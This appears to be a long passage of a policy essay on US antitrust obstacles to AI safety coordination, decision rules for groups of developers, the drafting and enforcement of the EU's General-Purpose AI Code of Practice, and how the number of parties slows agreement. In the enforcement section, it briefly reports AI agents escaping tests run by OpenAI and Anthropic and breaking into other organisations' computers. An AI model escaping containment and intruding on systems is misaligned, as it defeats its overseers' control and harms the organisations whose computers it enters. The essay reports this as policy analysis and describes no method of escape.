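Felstead finds a model for such an exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The Act covers threats to information systems, so it may not protect companies that share a prompt that produces instructions for a biological weapon. A draft bill by the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead supports, would protect them by exempting exchanges of information or assistance about any "frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop conduct that would be illegal without the exemption. The draft does not mention promises to delay a model, and a court would probably not treat such a promise as an exchange of information.

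The two agencies could also issue guidance, which is faster than legislation but offers weaker protection. Companies would know how the agencies intend to act, and courts may find the guidance persuasive. But guidance can't create a new exemption or stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and new agency leaders can reverse it.

Developers can already ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers have stayed away because a refusal to say would leave them more exposed than before they asked. Even a favourable answer states only the department's present intention. He also mentions, as a possibility for later study, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry that carry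 a defence against antitrust claims.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000 until December 2024, US companies could consult joint guidelines from the Justice Department and the FTC on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume an agreement lawful. One covered collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research collaborations if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for them. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026), the agencies considered such documents out of date and referred companies to the statutes and case law.

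The withdrawal left the law unchanged, but developers lost a published method of analysis, including the agencies' assurance that they would apply the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary to a beneficial collaboration. Developers could have cited that assurance to defend a release threshold attached to a joint testing programme. The withdrawal also removed a safe harbour, though Felstead thinks its limits on market share and competing research would probably have excluded the largest developers anyway.

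In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain, with comments due by 24 April. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". No replacement had appeared by July, according to aicentral. After the September dispute, Mondaq said the Justice Department was still considering updated guidance.

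### The waiver dispute

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that leading developers coordinate on common safety standards and limits to development. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the essay but said his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Three days later the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to coordinate on safety.

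Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because "safety" covers all four agreements. Existing law allows developers to discuss jailbreaks and tests, but it may not allow them to agree on limits to the computing power each uses for training, which Amodei also suggested. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq interprets him as distinguishing between sharing information about threats and conduct that enforcers would consider cartel-like.

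On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay formed an illegal pact to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

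Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, although Lehane's remark about several weeks of talks gives the plaintiffs something more to investigate. They must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500 describes a comparable case about internet search. Consumers claimed that Google's contracts had held back innovation, but a judge dismissed the claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. The Legal 500's November summary of the AI case mentions no ruling.

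### Could a waiver entrench the leaders?

Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worries that regulation makes it expensive to enter the market, and that an exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with one another. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest of his own because he runs a smaller competitor, but his argument could still be right.

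A pause among the leaders would help companies like Cohere, which could catch up, but only until these challengers reach the same threshold. If everyone must then stop, the leaders keep their place for as long as the pause lasts.

A better reply to Gomez's objection is to limit what the exemption covers. Letting developers exchange jailbreaks gives Anthropic no power over Cohere, especially if Cohere may join the exchange, but letting them agree on release conditions could give it a great deal. The objection is therefore weak against a law like the Law Reform Institute's draft and strong against a waiver for joint limits on training. If a public authority set the training limits instead, developers wouldn't need a waiver, but they could still lobby for limits that suit them.

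### What the authorities have done since

The FTC has said little publicly beyond its chairman's scepticism. At the Justice Department, Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered a meeting to any frontier lab that wanted one, and that none had asked. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Koenig describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had described the one he wanted as narrow.

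Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would not cover a pause. An unnamed source told Claims Journal in September that the annual defence bill now included the proposal. Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" an exemption in the bill earlier in the year, which leaves some doubt about whether it was still there.

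The 2015 cybersecurity law, which Felstead uses as the model for a new exemption, was due to expire on 11 December 2026. The House version of the same defence bill would extend it to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill was still unfinished on 1 December, so the law may lapse.

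The European Commission has shown interest in pacing but has not said how competition law would apply to it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in September to invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. Such an invitation would not exempt the labs from Article 101.

### How much cooperation the law deters

Felstead doubts that most safety collaboration would break the law, but argues that legal uncertainty deters it anyway. His evidence is mainly what companies and officials have said, including Anthropic's request for guidance in 2024. Nobody has counted the projects that developers abandoned on legal advice, and a company that would rather not share can use antitrust law as an excuse. No lab had asked Woodward for a meeting, which suggests that legal doubt was not the labs' most pressing problem, although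 they may have stayed away because they feared his answer.

Developers' conduct also suggests that the law seldom stops well-advised companies from sharing information or testing each other's models. The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed their sharing agreement three months after the guidelines were withdrawn, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. The law did make cooperation slower and more expensive, since part of the Forum's year of preparation went on legal protections. Guidance would most help small developers without specialist lawyers, who may well decide not to join any such effort.

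A careful lawyer would tell developers not to sign an agreement to pause. Each could still announce that it will delay and hope that the others follow. This might be enough if each developer prefers to delay as long as the others do (an assurance problem). It isn't enough if each would gain by releasing while the others wait (a prisoner's dilemma), which calls for a penalty. Rivals who agreed to punish one another for releasing would be in even more legal trouble, but a regulator with the necessary powers could impose the penalty lawfully. In the meantime, separate announcements also carry some risk, since the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit rely on public statements of this kind as evidence of a pact.

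## Decision rules and who has the final say

Even when competition law allows developers to agree on something, such as a common test, they still need a decision rule, which sets out whose agreement the group needs before it has decided. Suppose ten developers draft a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and nine accept it. The decision rule determines whether the tenth can block it.

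### Five rules

| Rule | Who can block | Whom the others can overrule | What dissenters may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: every party must agree | Any party | Nobody | Refuse, or ask for changes in return for agreeing |
| Consensus: no party sustains a serious objection, and nobody counts votes | A party that keeps up an objection the chair accepts as serious | Parties whose objections the chair considers minor | Keep objecting, or stand aside and put their reasons on record |
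| Qualified majority: a set share above half must agree, here eight of ten | Any three parties together | One or two parties | Vote against and look for allies |
| Independent chairs decide after consultation | No participant | Every participant | Comment, criticise in public or refuse to sign |
| One lead party decides | Only the lead party | Everyone else | Complain, go to court or leave |

A contract between two companies requires unanimity, so either OpenAI or Anthropic could end their talks on mutual testing by not signing. Consensus depends heavily on how the chair treats objections, since accepting them all gives every party a veto, while dismissing most of them makes the process close to a majority vote. The US Commerce Department acted as a lead party in June when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic complied but publicly disputed the decision.

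The formal decision rule matters less when one party can act alone. If nine developers vote to hold back a dangerous capability but no one can stop the tenth from selling it, the tenth has a veto in practice, even if the group decides by majority.

### Bargaining costs and the cost of losing

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, is the classic analysis of how many members of a group should have to agree to a decision. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider which rule a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the group will have to decide. As more members have to agree, the person can expect less harm from decisions that go against their wishes, and none under unanimity, because anyone can refuse a harmful proposal. But bargaining also takes more time and effort. The best rule sets the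 number who must agree so that the sum of the expected harm and the bargaining effort is as small as possible.

The difficulty of bargaining rises most steeply near unanimity. If any six of ten developers are enough, the others can replace one that demands too much for its vote. If all ten must agree, none can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the benefit. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, adds that each party has reason to hide what it wants. Its example is towns where any 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules, and it notes that 80% consent is much easier to get than 100%. Zoning is only an analogy for AI, but the same reasoning suggests that it is easier to get agreement from any six of ten developers than from all members of a group of six.

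The best decision rule depends on what is being decided, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten developers must choose *k*, the number of them who must consent to a decision. Each developer loses *k*² points to bargaining. Each also loses points by being outvoted. For a routine test standard, where a poor choice is mostly a nuisance, this loss is 12 points for every developer whose consent is not required. Each developer's total loss is then *k*² + 12(10 − *k*), which is lowest when six must consent. For a decision to withhold a model, which could cost a developer much of its revenue, the 12 becomes 48, and the total is lowest when all ten must consent.

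| Developers that must agree | Test standard | Withholding a model, no hurry | Withholding a model, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 388 | 400 |
| 6 | **84** | 228 | **336** |
| 8 | 88 | 160 | 352 |
| 10 | 100 | **100** | 400 |

For choosing the test standard, the best rule requires six developers to agree. For withholding a model, unanimity is best if there is no hurry, which fits Buchanan and Tullock's view that people want something close to a veto over decisions that could hurt them badly. The last column assumes that the burden of bargaining is four times as great because the dangerous model stays on sale while the developers negotiate, and six is then the best number again. High stakes therefore favour unanimity only if delay does little harm.

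Much of the harm from delay would fall on the public, who have no seat in this group. Developers that left the public out of their calculations would use the middle column and give each developer a veto. The effect of a unanimity rule also depends on how the question is worded, because the least worried developer decides for everyone if the vote is on withholding a model, and the most worried one does if it is on releasing it.

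The model also doesn't always produce a single best majority. *The ambiguity of determining the optimal majority* (2026) points out that the costs may be lowest under unanimity or when people make no joint decision, and that several majorities may tie for the lowest costs.

Buchanan and Tullock note that a group can avoid bargaining altogether by letting one person decide, but its members will accept this only if they don't expect that person to harm them. Independent chairs are a compromise. They make bargaining easier because no participant's consent is essential, and losing is less harmful because the chairs have no model of their own to sell and participants can refuse to sign.

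### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The European Union had independent chairs write its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code details how companies can meet the EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires providers to document these models and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, organised the drafting and aimed to finish by May 2025.

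According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and held an online opening meeting on 30 September. Nearly 1,000 people attended, including developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, campaigners and academics. The AI Office set up four working groups and appointed their 13 chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. In each round, the chairs published a draft, participants commented on it at meetings or in writing, and the chairs decided what to change.

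The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. According to the European Commission's text, the chairs drew on nearly 430 submissions and left most references to the Act's provisions for later versions. The working groups discussed the draft the following week. EOC's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, a repost of the official announcement, says that the organisers would invite a "balanced set" of participants to speak and let everyone respond through interactive tools. It is hard to see how else a discussion of this size could work, since 250 people sharing a two-hour meeting equally would have had 29 seconds each.

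The second draft followed on 19 December. In their opening statement, published by the European Commission, the chairs said they had concentrated on clarifications, essential details and proportionality (matching the demands to the size of the risk) because they had had little time since receiving feedback. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment, a period that included Christmas.

The third draft, on 11 March, changed more. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes a more streamlined text, with two commitments for all providers and 16 safety and security commitments for the most advanced ones. A new form let companies record the required documentation in one place, and the copyright section was simpler. The chairs also dropped performance indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments. They warned in the European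 Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation, but the Commission still expected the final text in May.

The final code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late and 23 days before the duties it explains took effect. Even so, many standards committees are slower. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, down from 16, but the chairs could have merged commitments rather than removed them, so the lower number doesn't prove that they weakened the chapter.

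### What the chairs could not decide

The chairs had the final say on the code's wording, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged whether it was adequate. Each company decided whether to sign.

The chairs also could not decide how many companies the safety chapter would apply to. They wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the copy of *Safety & Security Chapter* hosted by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years, but they could only ask the Commission to update it.

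The code leaves the decision to release a model with developers. Its safety chapter requires each signatory to adopt a framework that sets out levels of risk, the safeguards for each level and the signatory's own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also describe whether and how outside parties, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead, but it could meet this requirement by stating that they have no influence. The code therefore makes the decision easier for the AI Office to examine, but does not make withholding a model a joint decision.

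### Unequal access

Companies that made general-purpose models had more access to the chairs than other participants. They could attend the same meetings as everyone else and were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs, because the code was mainly addressed to them. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, before any draft existed, and the Commission's timetable listed a fourth round of these workshops for late March 2025. The chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops with civil society groups and downstream companies, which build products on other firms' models, until they published the third draft, when the text was already in its last drafting round.

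There is a reasonable case for meeting developers separately, since they know which tests they can run and what those tests cost. But developers also benefit from easier rules, so the meetings gave them an opportunity to weaken the code. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups largely found the drafts too restrictive, while civil society and safety campaigners thought the drafters gave in too easily to technology companies. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act also pressed the Commission not to let the code weaken it.

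The timetable shows that access was unequal, but not that the developers' workshops caused any particular change. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and cites an article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati accusing US companies of weakening it. Confirming that charge would require comparing what companies asked for in the workshops with what the chairs changed afterwards.

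Inviting everyone equally would not have solved the whole problem, because participation takes staff and money. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the same difficulty in European product standards, where consumer organisations struggle to take part because they lack resources. Product standards are only an analogy, since private standards bodies write them rather than chairs chosen by a public authority. *Democratising AI* (2023) raises another objection to such consultations, because participants usually select themselves. The result may therefore have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, since even a large group of volunteers does not necessarily represent the people the rules protect.

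The EU has since tried a more even arrangement for the AI Act's Advisory Forum. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one for commercial and one for non-commercial views. The Forum only advises, so neither co-chair can block a rule.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), as well as Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI is not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the code covers, because the Commission's earlier list had 28 names, and the eight that have since been dropped were all small or little-known organisations.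 One company has joined since then.

Meta, the Forum's sixth member, refused to sign the code on 18 July 2025. *AI Act*, an analysis by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, calls the refusal categorical. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Partial signature was possible because the code has three separately written chapters. A developer that objected to one did not have to reject the others, whereas a single text would have forced xAI to choose between signing everything and signing nothing.

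### The legal force behind the code

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still meet the legal duties in the Act that the code explains. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while other companies must prove compliance by different means. UGGC Avocats says the Commission has also announced stricter checks on companies that don't sign.

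The code may affect even the companies that refused to sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. His firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen the requests from the companies' side. If he is right, the chairs in effect wrote the standard the AI Office will apply to all providers.

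The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the office can restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

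The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. One group of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

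The harder case is that of the agents that escaped from tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. The Commission had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays Euronews' reporting.

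Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the rules do not cover the test itself but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both companies signed the code, and its safety chapter commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, so it would be awkward for either to argue that its tests are no concern of the AI Office. But the code is voluntary and cannot give the Commission powers beyond those in the Act, so a court may still have to decide whether the Act applies.

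The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed people, that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had fined neither company.

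In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission mostly asked questions. Several civil society groups and researchers want it to go further. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about test results and computing power. Without such checks, signing the code would require little more of a careless developer than saying it is careful.

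### Better rules or wider acceptance?

The chairs of the safety chapter called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". They may be right, but they were judging their own work. The complaints from both industry and civil society do not settle how good it is or show that it is balanced, because a text can demand too much paperwork and still allow too much risk.

The drafts give some evidence that consultation made the code easier to use. The Commission says the chairs based the third draft's improvements on feedback, and the new documentation form and simpler copyright section are the kind of changes users ask for. The effect on safety is harder to judge, because dropping performance indicators could have removed measures that didn't work or made it harder to catch a company that fell short.

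Wide consultation also left some of the text unclear. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the final version, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out to explain how companies should interpret Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report focuses on the requirement to define and assign these responsibilities because it considers that part most in need of clarification.

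Acceptance is easier to observe, since five of the six largest US companies in the Forum signed. But they had legal reasons to sign, and might have done so after a much smaller consultation. Meta was entitled to attend the developers' workshops and still refused to sign. xAI accepted one chapter and rejected two others from the same process, which suggests that it cared more about what a chapter required than about how the chairs had consulted.

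In a fairer test, independent experts would rate the first and final drafts without knowing which was which. The chairs recommended reviewing the safety chapter about every two years, so the first review would be due in 2027. The AI Office could run this test then and publish which comments led to which changes.

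## How the number of parties affects speed

The EU code took a little over nine months from its opening meeting to its final text, with nearly 1,000 people invited to comment. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a two-company testing contract in 2026 and had not signed one by late September. The number of participants alone doesn't determine how long a joint decision takes. More parties can still slow a decision, because the group has more conversations to hold, more members who might refuse and more offices to wait for. Each of these causes has its own formula, and they grow at very different rates as parties are added.

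### Conversations, refusals and waiting

Suppose a group wants to publish a joint warning about a jailbreak, and every member must approve the text. A group of three might be OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A group of eight might be the Frontier Model Forum's six members plus the British and American testing institutes. A group of 100 might include developers, cloud providers and public authorities from around the world.

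If every pair of parties has to talk, a group of *n* parties has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Each party has *n* − 1 others to talk to, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the number of links.

If each of *n* parties accepts the text with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them accept is *p* to the power *n*. Even if each party is unlikely to refuse, the chance that at least one refuses is therefore high in a large group.

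Lawyers and managers at each party also need time to clear the text. Suppose that each party takes *m* days on average, that the parties work independently, and that a party which has not yet answered is equally likely to answer on any given day, however long it has had the text (an exponential distribution). With *n* parties, the first answer arrives after *m*/*n* days on average, the second after another *m*/(*n* − 1) days, and so on until the last, which takes *m* days more. The expected wait for the last answer is therefore *m*(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*).

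The table uses invented values, with a 95% chance that each party accepts and an average clearance time of five days.

| Parties | Pairwise links | Chance that all agree | Expected wait for the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 86% | 9 days |
| 8 | 28 | 66% | 14 days |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.6% | 26 days |

Increasing the number of parties from eight to 100 less than doubles the wait for the last answer, but it reduces the chance of agreement from about two in three to less than one in a hundred. If a refusal means writing a new draft with the same chance of agreement and clearing it again, three parties need 11 days on average, eight need 20 days, and 100 need about 12 years.

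Requiring only 90 of the 100 parties to agree removes most of that delay. The first draft then passes about 99% of the time, and 90 answers arrive after about 11 days. Large groups are therefore very slow if each member has a veto, but they can be much faster under other rules.

### What the formulas leave out

Most groups work through a secretariat instead of having every pair of members negotiate separately. The secretariat is a permanent staff that prepares the group's decisions and holds its confidential information. If each party deals only with the secretariat, 100 parties need 100 links rather than 4,950. The EU's AI Office and independent chairs had this role for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which made it possible for so many people to take part. A secretariat can become a bottleneck, but its work grows in proportion to the number of members rather than the square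 of that number.

A good secretariat can also make refusals less likely by asking members about their objections before it circulates a draft. With eight parties, if each one's chance of accepting rises from 95% to 99%, the chance that all accept rises from 66% to 92%.

Parties also imitate one another. If seven developers copy the eighth, the chance that all eight agree is 95%, the same as for one developer alone. But if the eighth refuses, the others refuse too, and a majority rule, which protects a proposal against a few independent refusals, does not help.

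Clearance times are also correlated, because offices close for the same holidays and may all be waiting for the same test result. Their answers then arrive close together, and the last one comes sooner than the formula predicts. But the formula assumes that every office gets the text on the same day. If the text goes from one office to the next, the average waits add up to 40 days for eight parties and 500 days for 100.

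The formulas' most important omission is strategy. They count a party that has not answered as busy or undecided, but in a real negotiation it may have decided long ago and be waiting for the others to give in.

### Waiting for the other side to concede

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared ways for companies to settle on a common technical standard. In a committee, companies talk before any of them makes an irreversible choice. In their market model, companies don't talk, and they coordinate only if one commits first and the others follow. The market can fail because two companies may commit to different standards at the same time. A committee is more likely to end with one standard, but it takes longer because it can become a war of attrition, in which each side keeps insisting on its own proposal in the hope that the other will concede.

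Suppose OpenAI and Google want a common test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and each wants the group to adopt the test it already uses. Using invented numbers, say a company gains 10 points if the group adopts its own test and 6 if the group adopts its rival's, and both companies lose 1 point for each week without agreement. A company that concedes immediately gets 6 points. Holding out for a week could gain it 4 more, but that is worth losing 1 point only if the rival has at least a 25% chance of conceding that week.

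If both companies are equally stubborn, each concedes at this rate, and the dispute lasts two weeks on average. If winning were worth 14 points instead of 10, the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs would double to 8, and the average dispute would last four weeks. The length of the dispute depends on the size of this gap relative to what each company loses by waiting.

The delay also reduces each company's expected score to 6 points, when a coin toss on the first day would have given each an expected 8. The expected score is only 6 because each company is indifferent between holding out and conceding at once, and conceding at once gives it 6.

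Despite these delays, Farrell and Saloner find that the committee outperforms the market, even after they account for the value of speed. They also model a mixture of the two, in which companies negotiate but any of them may commit on its own during the talks. In this model, such commitments improve the committee's results.

Anthropic made a weaker move of this kind when it published its jailbreak-grading criteria early, because it could still have changed the criteria. The Frontier Model Forum's similar draft may have followed Anthropic's lead, or other Forum members may have influenced Anthropic first.

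### Evidence from internet standards

The best measurements of this kind of delay come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that run the internet. Its first meeting, in 1986, had 21 participants, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000 (Simcoe, 2006, *Delay and de jure standardization*). The internet also became a commercial network in the early 1990s. Like AI coalitions, the IETF brings together companies that must agree on shared rules while selling competing products, though the comparison is only an analogy.

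Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, asked whether commercial conflict had slowed the IETF. The article's 2010 manuscript follows 2,601 drafts that participants submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. A standard took an average of 774 days, just over two years, from first draft to last.

Simcoe measured commercial conflict by calculating the percentage of email domains on each working group's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations, using the year before a draft appeared. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A higher ratio suggested that the technology was closer to the market and that more companies had a product to protect. Across the IETF, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

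Commercial groups may work on harder technology than academic groups, which could also slow them down. To account for this, Simcoe used as a control the documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment without endorsing them. These go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them because nobody has to comply with them. If commercial participation delays standards but not these documents, conflict over the standards is a likely cause.

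Simcoe found that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, so the total added time was nearly eight months. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When he compared only documents from the same working group, the figure fell to 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months. When he corrected for the possibility that authors had moved controversial proposals off the standards track, it rose to 12.3 days per point, or about a year.

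The delay was also greatest for standards close to applications, such as those for messaging, where companies were inventing new products. Lower-level standards, such as those for routing data, were already well established, and companies had less to gain by fighting over them. This pattern supports Simcoe's explanation, because a general decline in the IETF's efficiency would probably have slowed both kinds of standard.

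### Conflict or headcount?

Simcoe's results leave open the possibility that the number of participants matters. He did not report a separate effect of committee size. Average times rose by about 49 days a year for standards and about 31 days a year for documents without endorsement. Commercial conflict can explain the difference between these increases, but most of the increase was common to both. More complicated technology, overloaded reviewers or larger groups could all have contributed to that common increase.

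The argument that conflict matters more than the number of parties therefore rests partly on theory. In Simcoe's model, each member of a committee sponsors a proposal, and adding members can lengthen or shorten the delay. Members of a very large committee have little reason to hold out because each has a small chance of winning. Simcoe also observes that large committees often divide into a few coalitions of similar strength. If 100 developers form three camps, their dispute may be more like one between three parties than one between 100.

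The model also allows members to make concessions, which a simple war of attrition does not. Delay can then be useful, because the proposals improve while the committee waits. It becomes excessive only if winning brings private benefits and the losers are hard to compensate. Simcoe notes that standards bodies are often reluctant to allow compensating payments between members because they fear antitrust lawsuits. For the same reason, OpenAI's lawyers might advise against paying Google to accept OpenAI's test, even if both companies would be better off.

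Members without commercial interests do not necessarily speed up decisions. Standards with an author from a university or non-profit organisation took about five months longer, compared with the same control. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer in a compromise, because they usually work on one or two standards and can't trade a concession in one committee for support in another. The evidence is weaker than for commercial participation, since the effect fell to about three months and lost statistical significance when he compared documents within the same group. But a university or testing institute that joins a group of AI developers could also have less to offer in a compromise.

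### Trade agreements and the European Union

Studies of international bodies measure membership more directly. These are also analogies, because governments negotiate under different pressures from companies.

Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. The talks lasted 28 months on average, and those with more countries took longer. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of countries makes unfinished talks about 36% less likely to conclude at any given time, and that having members from different regions makes them about half as likely to conclude. Each effect remains when the study controls for the other, so both the number of countries and the differences between them seem to matter.

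The link between the number of parties and speed is less consistent in world trade rounds. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. But 38 participants finished in seven months at Torquay in 1951, and the Dillon Round a decade later took 22 months with only 26. Moser and Rose warn against generalising from so few cases. Later rounds also covered more subjects, which may explain some of the extra time.

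The European Union grew suddenly in May 2004, when ten countries joined and raised its membership from 15 to 25. Toshkov (2017), in *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity*, compared laws proposed before and after that date and found almost no difference in how long they took overall, although many people had expected gridlock. Directives, which set goals that national laws must meet, passed faster after enlargement. More than 60% of those proposed after it passed within two years, compared with slightly under 50% before.

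Enlargement probably didn't cause the improvement. Toshkov points out that the EU was also making more use of early agreements between its institutions, which shorten the process. *The impact of the EU enlargement on the speed of decision-making* also finds that lawmaking sped up in 2004, and partly credits new rules of procedure that the Council, where national governments vote, adopted just before the new members joined. These rules may have offset a delay caused by the additional members.

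Researchers disagree about the EU's longer history too. Toshkov lists some studies that conclude enlargement slows decisions and others that find no effect. Golub criticises the statistical methods of four earlier studies and reports that, for the most important types of law, decisions became faster with enlargement and with qualified majority voting. They became slower when governments wanted extremely different things and when the European Parliament gained power.

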